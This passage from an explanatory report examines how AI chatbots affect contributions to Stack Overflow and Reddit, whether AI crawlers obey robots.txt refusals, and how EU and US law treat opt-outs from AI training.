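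HaeB worries about access for everyone else. The foundation's principles support a "right to fork", which lets anyone copy a whole wiki and restart it elsewhere for any purpose. HaeB thinks this right is very likely a major reason Wikipedia carries no advertising, since editors who disliked ads could copy the encyclopedia and leave. If the foundation blocks mass downloads to keep out AI companies, editors lose the ability to leave this way too. These are the views of a few vocal people and don't show what most contributors want.

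### Are people writing less?

If Stack Overflow blocks a crawler, programmers can still read the existing answers, and an AI developer may be able to buy access. But if a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting a question, there is no public answer for anyone to read or train on. Chatbots could therefore reduce the supply of new pages even on a site with no restrictions.

Most of the evidence on new pages comes from Stack Overflow. Its users posted between 240,000 and 280,000 questions a month from September 2021 to January 2023, according to *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024). From April 2023 the monthly total stayed below 180,000. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But simple before-and-after counts also include the effects of anything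 else that changed, and the number of questions had already peaked in 2014.

A better-known 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compares Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT seemed likely to have less effect. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to those sites. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), puts the fall at 25% within six months.

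The fall was steepest for the most widely used programming languages. This fits the explanation that people had switched to ChatGPT, which had presumably been trained on more text about those languages than about others.

The loss would matter less if people had taken only their easy questions to ChatGPT, but the evidence on this is mixed. The preprint found no significant change in how users rated posts, which suggests that the site did not lose mainly poor ones. However, later studies summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that the remaining questions were harder, longer and better documented.

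Other estimates vary widely. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists one study that found a 14% fall on Stack Overflow, after an earlier version of the study had reported 2.6%, and another that found an 8.3% fall in Reddit advice communities. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no decline in Reddit communities for developers.

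Ibrahim and Zaki think much of this disagreement comes from trends that were already under way. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities that a chatbot can't easily replace, such as knitting. They counted posts from December 2022 to May 2023 and in the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

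Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. The analysis often produced false effects as large as the published ones. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's launch, but those communities had already been shrinking at about 18% a year. Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether AI-written posts had hidden a fall in posts by people. The share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones, too little to hide even the 8.3% fall.

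This makes the Reddit declines doubtful, but it doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT on Stack Overflow. The main results cover only the first six months, when far fewer people used chatbots. Someone with a legal problem may also want to hear from others who have had it, while someone with a broken program usually just wants it fixed. A comparison with other websites can't rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow, such as its rules and moderation. Still, a drop of at least a quarter between January and April 2023 is hard to explain as a gradual decline. ChatGPT probably sped up the site's decline, but nobody has established by how much.

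The evidence that people are contributing less writing is weaker for Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which popular new articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others did, but there were only weak signs that people edited them less.

### Does blocking help the site?

The best evidence on how blocking affects a site's traffic comes from newspapers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman followed 30 large news sites, 24 of which disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt at various times from mid-2023. They compared sites that had blocked crawlers with those that had not yet blocked them or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, sites had about 7% fewer weekly visits than expected from the comparison.

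That figure is uncertain. In one commercial dataset, the confidence interval runs from a 13% fall to a 1% fall. In a panel that records only human browsing, it runs from a 14% fall to a 2% rise, so the whole effect could be due to chance. When Zhao and Berman followed the sites for longer, the estimates stayed negative but lost statistical significance after about 20 weeks.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less, so fewer people thought to visit them. Six weeks seems too short for training to cause this, because a new rule against GPTBot affects only later models. Chatbots also sent few readers to news sites at the time. Something else may have changed at these companies, although their traffic showed no unusual trend beforehand and 19 of the 24 made no other changes to robots.txt.

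The result doesn't apply well to volunteer sites. Even among news publishers, the estimate for those ranked 101st to 500th was close to zero. Wikipedia reportedly gets 70 to 80% of its traffic through search, and blocking GPTBot doesn't affect its Google ranking. Many copies of its articles also exist elsewhere, so chatbots would still repeat its content and mention it by name after a block. The main estimates cover only the period before AI Overviews and the wider use of AI search, ending before May 2024. A site that now blocks search and retrieval crawlers as well as training crawlers could lose more.

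There is also no good evidence that blocking training crawlers brings readers back. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured a loss of readers caused by summaries in Google Search, and blocking GPTBot or Google-Extended does not affect those summaries.

### Different complaints need different remedies

| Complaint | What would help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | Rate limits, bulk downloads, crawlers that identify themselves | Readers still get their answers elsewhere, without any credit to the source |
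| Lost readers | Control over AI summaries and retrieval | Models can still answer from what they learned in training |
| Missing credit | Names and links in AI answers | Developers can rarely trace what a model learned in training |
| Unpaid commercial use | Payment for access or permission | The money usually goes to the platform |
| Contributors' objections | A say in the site's policy | Contributors disagree with one another |

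Some of these remedies conflict. Offering a bulk download reduces server load, but it also makes training easier, which doesn't help contributors who object to training. Stack Exchange's login and pledge support its aim of getting paid, but they may lead developers who would have used the free download to crawl the pages instead. An open site whose main problem is server load might do better to make bulk copying easier, whereas Stack Exchange has made it harder.

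## Do AI developers respect a refusal?

In the tests so far, most of the large developers' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt. Programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user asked a question did worse. Text can also reach a corpus without any developer's crawler visiting the site, so a page could end up in future models even if every crawler obeyed.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say a site can use robots.txt to refuse training. They differ on whether robots.txt also applies to fetchers that act on a user's request.

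| Company | Collecting training data | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot follows robots.txt | Rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot follows robots.txt | Claude-User follows it too |
| Google | Honours a block on Google-Extended | Fetchers generally ignore robots.txt |
| Meta | FacebookBot follows robots.txt; no statement for Meta-ExternalAgent | No promise for Meta-ExternalFetcher |

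The Meta row may be out of date, because Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) recorded those policies for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, whose final version appeared in October 2025. They found no documentation for Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, doesn't say whether it follows robots.txt. Meta has not committed to the shared opt-out that four other companies backed in October 2026, though Abu-Fadel quotes its spokesman as supporting publishers' ability to express preferences.

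Until December 9, 2025, OpenAI's documentation said that robots.txt rules applied to all three of its agents: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. A revision that day limited the rules to the first two. PPC Land reports that OpenAI also widened ChatGPT-User's role to cover requests from custom GPTs, which are specialised versions of ChatGPT that users can build. PPC Land concludes that ChatGPT-User will now ignore robots.txt, though OpenAI says only that the rules "may not apply".

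OpenAI's argument that a person starts these visits has some merit. Nobody expects a web browser to check robots.txt before it opens a page, and asking a chatbot to read a page is a similar request. But a browser shows the page to the person, while ChatGPT-User passes it to software. Chen and colleagues think this arguably brings ChatGPT-User under robots.txt, although the standard doesn't mention user-triggered fetches. They also cite a study in which one question to a chatbot could trigger 10 to 40 fetches, unlike normal human browsing.

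The change makes a full refusal less worthwhile for site owners. A site that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User loses visibility in ChatGPT's search, as PPC Land points out, while ChatGPT may keep fetching its pages.

### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites that refused AI crawlers completely. One barred all crawlers with an asterisk rule, and the other listed the AI crawlers by name. From September 2024 to March 2025, the researchers logged every visit and identified crawlers by their stated names and network addresses. In November 2024, they also asked chatbots to open pages on the two sites.

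| Program | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Meta-ExternalAgent | Training | Complied |
| Bytespider | Training | Read robots.txt but did not comply |
| Amazonbot, Applebot, OAI-SearchBot | Search | Complied |
| ChatGPT-User | User requests | Complied when asked to open a page |
| Meta's assistant | User requests | Complied |
| 23 fetchers run by other companies | User requests | One complied |

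Four of the five training crawlers that visited therefore complied. Among all AI crawlers that visited uninvited, seven of nine complied. The other exception was ChatGPT-User, which visited once without reading robots.txt. The researchers could not explain why.

The 23 other fetchers served apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested robots.txt, one usually didn't, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug. A site owner who had read only OpenAI's promises would not have known these fetchers existed.

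Meta's crawlers also behaved differently from their documentation. Meta-ExternalFetcher, the documented name for its assistant, never appeared in the logs. The assistant instead used FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent, which Meta also used to collect training data. A site owner therefore could not have blocked training by crawler name without also blocking the assistant.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, most of whom did not trust AI companies to respect robots.txt. That looks too pessimistic for the big companies' named training crawlers. But the evidence comes from two small sites that developers had little reason to want, and a large archive of expert answers would be a harder test. Of the 24 AI names on the researchers' list, 15 never appeared in the six-month log. Three of those, including Google-Extended, are labels, and server logs can't be used to check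 whether companies respect them.

Perplexity's crawler was among those that never visited. The company promised in its documentation to respect robots.txt, but *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) says it was caught repeatedly ignoring the file.

Kim and colleagues tested three versions of robots.txt in 2025 and found that crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter, according to Chen and colleagues. AI crawlers complied more than search engine crawlers but less than the bots of companies that sell search-ranking advice. Some of the apparent violations came from programs that used another crawler's name. A crawler that obeys a mild rule may therefore ignore a complete ban. This makes the results from Liu and colleagues more reassuring, since both of their sites had complete bans.

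Chen and colleagues tested newer fetchers between September and November 2026. They asked the AI services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two sites they controlled. A tag in each page's address let them match every visit to a question. Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page visits, while ChatGPT-User never requested it.

Chen and colleagues' sites allowed all crawlers, so the experiment shows which fetchers checked the rules, not which would have obeyed a ban. The researchers still conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. They are probably right about OpenAI, because a fetcher can't follow rules it hasn't read. OpenAI could rely on a copy collected by another of its crawlers, but it doesn't promise this in its documentation. The change since November 2024, when ChatGPT-User checked the file and obeyed it, also fits the new policy.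 The evidence on xAI is weaker because its fetcher doesn't identify itself by name, so the researchers couldn't attribute a request for robots.txt to it.

Asking a fetcher to slow down worked no better. When an overloaded server replies with an error, the error can specify how long a program should wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues sent such a reply with a ten-second delay, and none of the three services waited ten seconds and then retried. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry at all, which at least adds no load to the server.

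### Blocking at the server

Site owners who don't trust a crawler can block it. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites under an ordinary browser name and then under two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. At least 1,433 sites (14%) blocked visits under the crawler names. Only 35 of those sites also restricted the same names in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt miss nearly all of this blocking.

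A block covers only the crawlers on its list, and website owners often can't see that list. Cloudflare did not publish the list for its one-click AI block, so Liu and colleagues inferred it by sending requests under about 600 names. The feature stopped 17 AI crawlers. Owners still needed the Google-Extended label in robots.txt to refuse Google's training.

### Statistics that mislead

Abu-Fadel cites data from ScalePost, a company that measures AI visibility. Over 30 days, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt. This does not by itself prove that the crawlers ignored the file when making the other 99.85% of requests.

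A crawler needs to read robots.txt only once to learn the rules for thousands of pages. The standard lets crawlers rely on a saved copy for up to 24 hours, and Search Engine World cites OpenAI as saying that changes affecting search take about that long to show up. If each of the four companies ran three crawlers and each crawler read the file once a day, a site would get 12 requests a day for robots.txt. ScalePost's figure works out at 1.5 million requests in a month, or about 1,000 per property per day if there were 50 properties. Some of the difference may come from properties that spread their pages over many hosts, each with its own file, but the crawlers still had plenty of opportunities to read the rules.

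A high share would not prove obedience either. Bytespider read the file and took the pages anyway.

Another popular figure comes from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI developers. It found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses, according to PPC Land. This comes closer to measuring disobedience, because it compares visits with what the sites had refused. But page fetchers act on users' requests, so the figure doesn't measure violations by training crawlers. Some of the visits may also have come from companies that never promised to apply robots.txt to such fetches.

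Total AI traffic is an even weaker measure of whether crawlers obey refusals, because most sites have not refused any AI crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026, and 467 of them did not mention any AI crawler. To measure disobedience, a survey would need to count each crawler's visits to pages it was asked not to access, and confirm that the visits really came from that crawler.

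### How refused text still reaches a corpus

Suppose the site with the tides article bars GPTBot, and OpenAI obeys. The article can still end up in OpenAI's training data if the company gets it from someone else.

Common Crawl is the most likely source. Lawenda calls it the main source of web data for training AI models, and many sites that refuse AI crawlers by name do not block its crawler, CCBot. If the tides site is one of them, CCBot may copy the article and a developer may download it from the archive, without CCBot or the developer's own crawler violating the site's rules. Even if the site now blocks CCBot, the archive may still hold earlier copies.

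Someone may also have republished the article on a site whose robots.txt allows all crawling. Republishing is common in the knowledge commons, where free licences encourage it. Volunteers, for example, have republished Stack Exchange's data dumps.

Developers can also buy text. *Putting GenAI on Notice* calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it covers only direct scraping. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, told Digiday that the companies behind the shared opt-out had not promised to avoid Common Crawl or data from third-party scrapers, according to Abu-Fadel. A developer could narrow this gap by checking every page against its source's current preferences before training, however it obtained the page. That would take more work than obeying robots.txt during a crawl, and it would still miss copies whose original source nobody recorded.

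A less obvious route into training data is through chat records. If a chatbot fetches the tides article to answer a question, parts of it may appear in the conversation. OpenAI says it doesn't train directly on pages fetched this way, but Liu and colleagues note that the text could get in if the company later trains on users' conversations. None of these studies measured how much text enters training data this way.

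Pages whose owners have refused AI crawlers can also turn up in chatbots' answers without any new training. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different made-up details. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to identify which crawler had supplied the text. Chatbots often repeated details shown only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search engine or chatbot company had stored a page, adding a ban to robots.txt or taking the site offline did little to keep the page out of answers.

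Chen and colleagues measured how long some of these stored copies last. After a page changed, OpenAI's service kept using the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more. If an owner adds a refusal and the page still appears in an answer later that day, the answer may be based on an old copy.

### The dispute over Common Crawl

Publishers and Common Crawl disagree about whether Common Crawl honours a removal request by hiding a publisher's pages in its search tools while keeping the copies in its archive. In November 2025, PPC Land summarised the complaint as Common Crawl supplying paywalled content to AI companies over publishers' objections.

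Common Crawl replied that it can't edit its published files without breaking them. That may well be true, but it doesn't excuse letting a publisher such as the New York Times believe its articles were gone.

Full deletion would stop new developers from downloading the articles, which matters for a newspaper with decades of paywalled reporting, but it would not remove the copies developers already have.

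## When does the law make a refusal binding?

Whether a refusal is binding depends mostly on where the copying takes place. In the European Union, a developer may copy public pages to train a model unless the rightholder has refused in a form that software can read. American copyright law has no such opt-out. Developers there rely on fair use, and courts consider what the developer did with a work and how that affects the work's market. A line in robots.txt has little bearing on either factor. Terms of service and technical blocks can support separate claims, but these are weaker than many site owners assume.

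### The EU's two mining exceptions

Training normally involves copying works into a dataset, which is illegal unless the developer has permission or an exception applies, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive has two exceptions for "text and data mining", which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends.

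Article 4 is open to everyone, including companies, and covers any work they can lawfully access. The permission ends under Article 4(3) if the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. For content published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. People can still read the page and link to it, but a developer who wants to train on it needs a licence or another exception.

Article 3 covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, that mine works for scientific research. Rightholders can't opt out of it, and Article 7 makes any contract term against it unenforceable. Copyright law therefore doesn't require a university that trains a model for research to obey a textbook site's robots.txt. The site may still take proportionate steps to protect its servers, such as limiting how fast the university downloads. Creative Commons' *Key Issues*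 (2026), written for a European Commission consultation, says the uncertain scope of both exceptions hurts public-interest research and asks the EU to clarify and broaden Article 3.

### The LAION case

The most detailed ruling on machine-readable reservations concerns a single photograph. LAION, a German nonprofit, built a free dataset that developers use to train image generators. In 2021 it took image addresses from an American dataset, downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It published the addresses and descriptions of the 5.85 billion that did, but not the images.

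One of the downloads was a preview of a photo by Robert Kneschke on a stock agency's website. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to the court press release in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Kneschke sued and lost in 2024, then lost again before the Hamburg Higher Regional Court on December 10, 2025.

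The appeal court found that both exceptions protected LAION. The research exception applied because LAION was a noncommercial research organisation, even though companies could also use its dataset. heise's *AI Training* notes that Kneschke had no way to opt out of this exception. The research exception was enough to decide the case, but the court also considered the general exception and found that the agency's ban was not a valid reservation.

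The court held that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it well enough to skip the content automatically. The agency's ban was an ordinary sentence that didn't mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether a ban on bots covered mining. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this in the second half of 2021.

The date of the copying matters because language models can now easily read a ban written in plain language. The lower court had already suggested in 2024 that this could make such a ban machine-readable. In *LAION Round 2* (Open Future, 2025), Paul Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying done in 2025. Courts elsewhere in the EU have also disagreed, in cases that did not involve AI training. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice.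 In October 2025 a Danish court held that a public web policy banning scraping could be enough.

In the 2024 audit, terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did, often through general bans on crawling like the stock agency's. If courts accept such terms as reservations of rights, the amount of text that developers need a licence for in the EU could grow several times over without any site changing its terms.

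Despite the ruling's reputation, the Hamburg court did not need to decide whether AI training counts as mining. LAION had not trained a model on the photo. It had checked the image against its description, and the court held that this check counted as mining.

Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the German court's decision date. If the court refers the case that day, a final answer is probably more than a year away.

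### The first case at the EU's top court

The Court of Justice had not ruled on AI training by early December 2026, but it was deliberating on its first case about generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had sued Google over the use of its articles in Gemini's training and answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published an opinion on November 3. Judges often follow the solution an Advocate General proposes, but they don't have to.

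Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and EU press publishers' special right covers only "online use", which in his view does not include training. He still addresses training for completeness, and concludes that the general mining exception usually allows it (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

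According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar's conditions bar developers from collecting text from obvious pirate sites or getting around technical protection. Developers must also respect machine-readable reservations, commonly made through robots.txt, and Szpunar expressly includes Google-Extended. Even terms of service could count as a reservation if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. That would go further than the Hamburg ruling and give legal force to many refusals that developers now ignore.

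Szpunar is less convincing on how to check compliance. He points to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires developers to publish. But under the official template, developers have to list only their largest sources, so a small site would usually not appear even if the developer had used its pages.

Not every court accepts that the exception covers training. A Munich court held in November 2025 that it covers copies made while assembling training material, but not copying that occurs when a model memorises text. The case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts, and it is under appeal. The main counterargument is that the AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to respect reservations under Article 4(3), which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training.

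Szpunar is more favourable to publishers on retrieval. A chatbot can report the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's right if it gets past a paywall or an effective block on scraping, or if its answer reuses so much of the wording that the reader no longer needs the original. Only publishers of journalism have this special right. A volunteer encyclopedia or a textbook would be unlikely to qualify, so its authors would have to rely on ordinary copyright.

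### The AI Act and the code of practice

An author enforcing a reservation in court must prove that a developer copied the work, and did so in a place where EU copyright law applies. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act adds a duty that doesn't depend on a lawsuit. Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must have a policy to identify and comply with reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive.

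This duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A site owner receives none of this money, but a regulator can demand documents that an outsider would never see.

The preamble to the AI Act says the duty should apply wherever the training took place. Otherwise a company could train in a country with looser rules and sell the model in Europe. A preamble can guide how courts read a law but can't create a duty by itself, so a developer might dispute that the duty covers training outside Europe.

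A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Under its copyright chapter, their crawlers must follow robots.txt and must not get around paywalls or similar protections. Companies also agree to avoid known piracy sites and to name a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both are still subject to the AI Act but must show compliance in another way.

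The promise about robots.txt covers crawlers that a company runs or has others run for it. It does not clearly cover text downloaded from an archive such as Common Crawl. The AI Act's duty is wider because it concerns reservations of rights rather than crawlers. A company that filters its own crawl but not its downloads would comply with the wording of the promise but might still violate the Act.

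### Which formats must developers recognise?

Besides robots.txt, the code covers formats that standards bodies adopt, and widely used ones that are "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. The Commission has been trying to list the second kind. It held a workshop in June 2026, where participants disagreed, and then postponed the next one. *Copyright & AI* (2026), published by the tech industry's Disruptive Competition Project, says the Commission had explored seven formats by September and argues that none is suitable.

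One of these formats is TDMRep, which French publishers developed. A site can use it to reserve mining rights in a separate file, in a page's code or in the information the server sends with the page. Another format, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, attaches the refusal to an individual file, such as a photo. The Disruptive Competition Project objects that websites routinely strip such information from uploaded files. It also complains that the Commission left tech trade associations out of the workshops. The group represents companies that would have to pay for compliance, but it is right that uploaded files lose this information.

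Very few sites use TDMRep so far. In each of five countries, Lawenda found TDMRep refusals on 1 to 173 domains, and the format was the main method for at most 1.73% of opt-outs. Such low use is a reason for the Commission not to rely on TDMRep alone, though site owners have little reason to adopt a format that no developer has to read.

Creative Commons wants an agreed standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. It says developers don't respect existing tools such as robots.txt and have difficulty determining copyright status. A registry organised by work could cover other people's copies of the tides article, which the original site's robots.txt can't. But someone would have to check who owns each work, and volunteers would need to know the registry exists.

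Robots.txt may also become more important in data protection law. In October 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) described draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. In the draft, the Board tells developers to avoid sites that block scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. Because the guidance concerns personal data, it would matter more for a forum where people discuss their health than for an article on tides.

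### Fair use in the United States

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying was fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The copyright statute does not list the owner's objection as a factor. A use counts as "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character, which weighs in the defendant's favour.

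Two judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use and highly transformative. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. But Alsup held that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, even if the company later trained on some of them.

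Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. With about 482,000 works at issue, the total could have been from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers past conduct and doesn't license future training. CEPA's description of the ruling as exonerating Anthropic leaves out the piracy claims that led to this settlement.

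In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but mainly because the authors had presented almost no evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought better-prepared plaintiffs would often win by showing "market dilution", in which a model produces so many competing works that people buy fewer of the originals. Alsup had rejected this idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce too many competitors.

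The judges also treated the pirated copies differently. Meta had used pirate libraries too, but Chhabria judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and found them fair use. A separate claim that Meta had passed copies on to others while downloading remained open.

Both judges rejected the argument that authors had lost the fees they could have charged for training licences. If a use is fair, the author has no right to charge for it, so the missing fee can't prove that the use was unfair. Blocking GPTBot and offering a paid licence therefore doesn't strengthen a site's case much under these rulings, unless the site can show some other harm.

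A federal court in Delaware had ruled the other way in February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a legal search tool. The judge found that this was not fair use, and an appeals court agreed to review the decision. Ross's tool was not generative AI and competed directly with Thomson Reuters, so the case most resembles a developer building a rival encyclopedia from Wikipedia. All three decisions come from trial judges, so they don't bind other courts.

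None of the cases about books involved a website that had refused crawlers. The distinction between bought and pirated copies is fairly clear for books, but it doesn't exist for a public page, because the server sends a copy to anyone who requests it. Getting around a paywall looks more like piracy. Ignoring robots.txt on an open page falls somewhere in between, and the book cases offer little guidance on it.

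### The New York Times case

The combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York could provide more guidance. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and the decision was still pending in early November. The publishers also want to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring the copies in the first place, a claim that Wikimedia's brief opposes.

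The US government has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the news organisations argue the companies want to be free to copy entire articles. Several outside briefs also argue against market dilution, the theory Chhabria had favoured. The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

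A victory for the publishers would be of limited help to volunteers. In the United States, copyright owners must register an American work before they can sue over it. To claim the fixed damages that made the Anthropic case so large, they usually must have registered it before the infringement. Newspapers register in bulk, but someone who writes an article on tides for a free website rarely registers it. That writer could claim only actual losses, which would be close to nothing for a free article.

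### Terms of service as a contract

A site can also argue that a developer broke its terms of service. The site doesn't need to own the copyright to make this claim, which is why Reddit relied on its user agreement when it sued Anthropic. But a contract needs agreement from both sides. American courts are reluctant to find a contract when a site merely links to its terms at the bottom of a page, and a crawler can collect the page without clicking "I agree".

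In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a web data company that Meta had sued, from scraping public pages while logged out. Terms are easier to enforce if the developer has opened an account or ticked a box, as Stack Exchange requires before it provides a data dump.

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law can override state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. In 2024 another judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, finding that X was trying to create a private copyright system over its users' posts.

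That reasoning is a serious problem for platforms in the knowledge commons, since volunteers own most of what these sites publish. Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone database, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accept it. Under that approach, a site that asks for an explicit promise has a better chance of enforcing a refusal than one that just posts a notice.

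### robots.txt and access-control law

American law also prohibits breaking into computers and getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Neither rule has helped sites much when the page is public and robots.txt is the only barrier.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, prohibits access "without authorization". In 2022 a federal appeals court in California found that this probably doesn't cover scraping pages anyone can open. The case concerned hiQ, a company that had copied public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn later won a separate claim that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, so scraping that doesn't violate the Act can still break a contract.

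The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI did this by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein rejected the claim and compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. The robots.txt standard supports this view, since it states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation.

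Passwords and paywalls are much more likely to count as access controls. Blocks on network addresses and CAPTCHAs are harder to classify, though Reddit's lawsuit over data taken from Google's search results may help settle whether they count. A site with an overloaded server could also sue for trespass, but it would need to identify who ran the crawler and show that the crawler had damaged or disrupted its equipment. Wikimedia's records of slow pages and extra costs are the kind of evidence that could show this.

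### One refusal under each law

Suppose a textbook site owns the copyright in its books and has not licensed them to anyone. Anyone can read the books without logging in, but the site's robots.txt bars a developer's training crawler by name, and its terms of service forbid AI training. The crawler copies the books anyway, and the developer trains a model on them.

| Law | Does the refusal bind the developer? | What could change the answer |
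|---|---|---|
| EU copyright, commercial developer | Probably yes, because robots.txt is a machine-readable reservation | A contrary ruling by the Court of Justice, or copying outside the EU |
| EU copyright, university research | No, rightholders can't opt out of the research exception | A purpose other than scientific research |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the developer needs a policy to identify and respect the refusal | The developer doesn't offer the model in the EU |
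| US copyright | Not by itself; the developer can argue fair use | Evidence that the model harms the market for the books |
| US contract law | Probably not, because the developer never accepted the terms | An account or a ticked box, if copyright law doesn't displace the claim |
| US access-control law | No, robots.txt doesn't control access | A login or paywall that the crawler gets around |

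## Does a noncommercial licence rule out training?

A noncommercial (NC) licence, such as the one OpenStax now lists for its textbooks, can rule out training only where a developer needs the copyright holder's permission. The licence grants that permission on the condition that the use is noncommercial. A developer who can rely on fair use or the EU's mining exception doesn't need permission, so the condition doesn't apply. If no exception applies, the condition very probably bars training for a paid product. But the appeal rulings that interpret this condition concern photocopies and a photograph, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

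### What the licence text permits

SPDX's *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial 4.0 International* reproduces the full text of CC BY-NC 4.0. The licence lets anyone copy, share and adapt a work for noncommercial purposes, meaning purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation."
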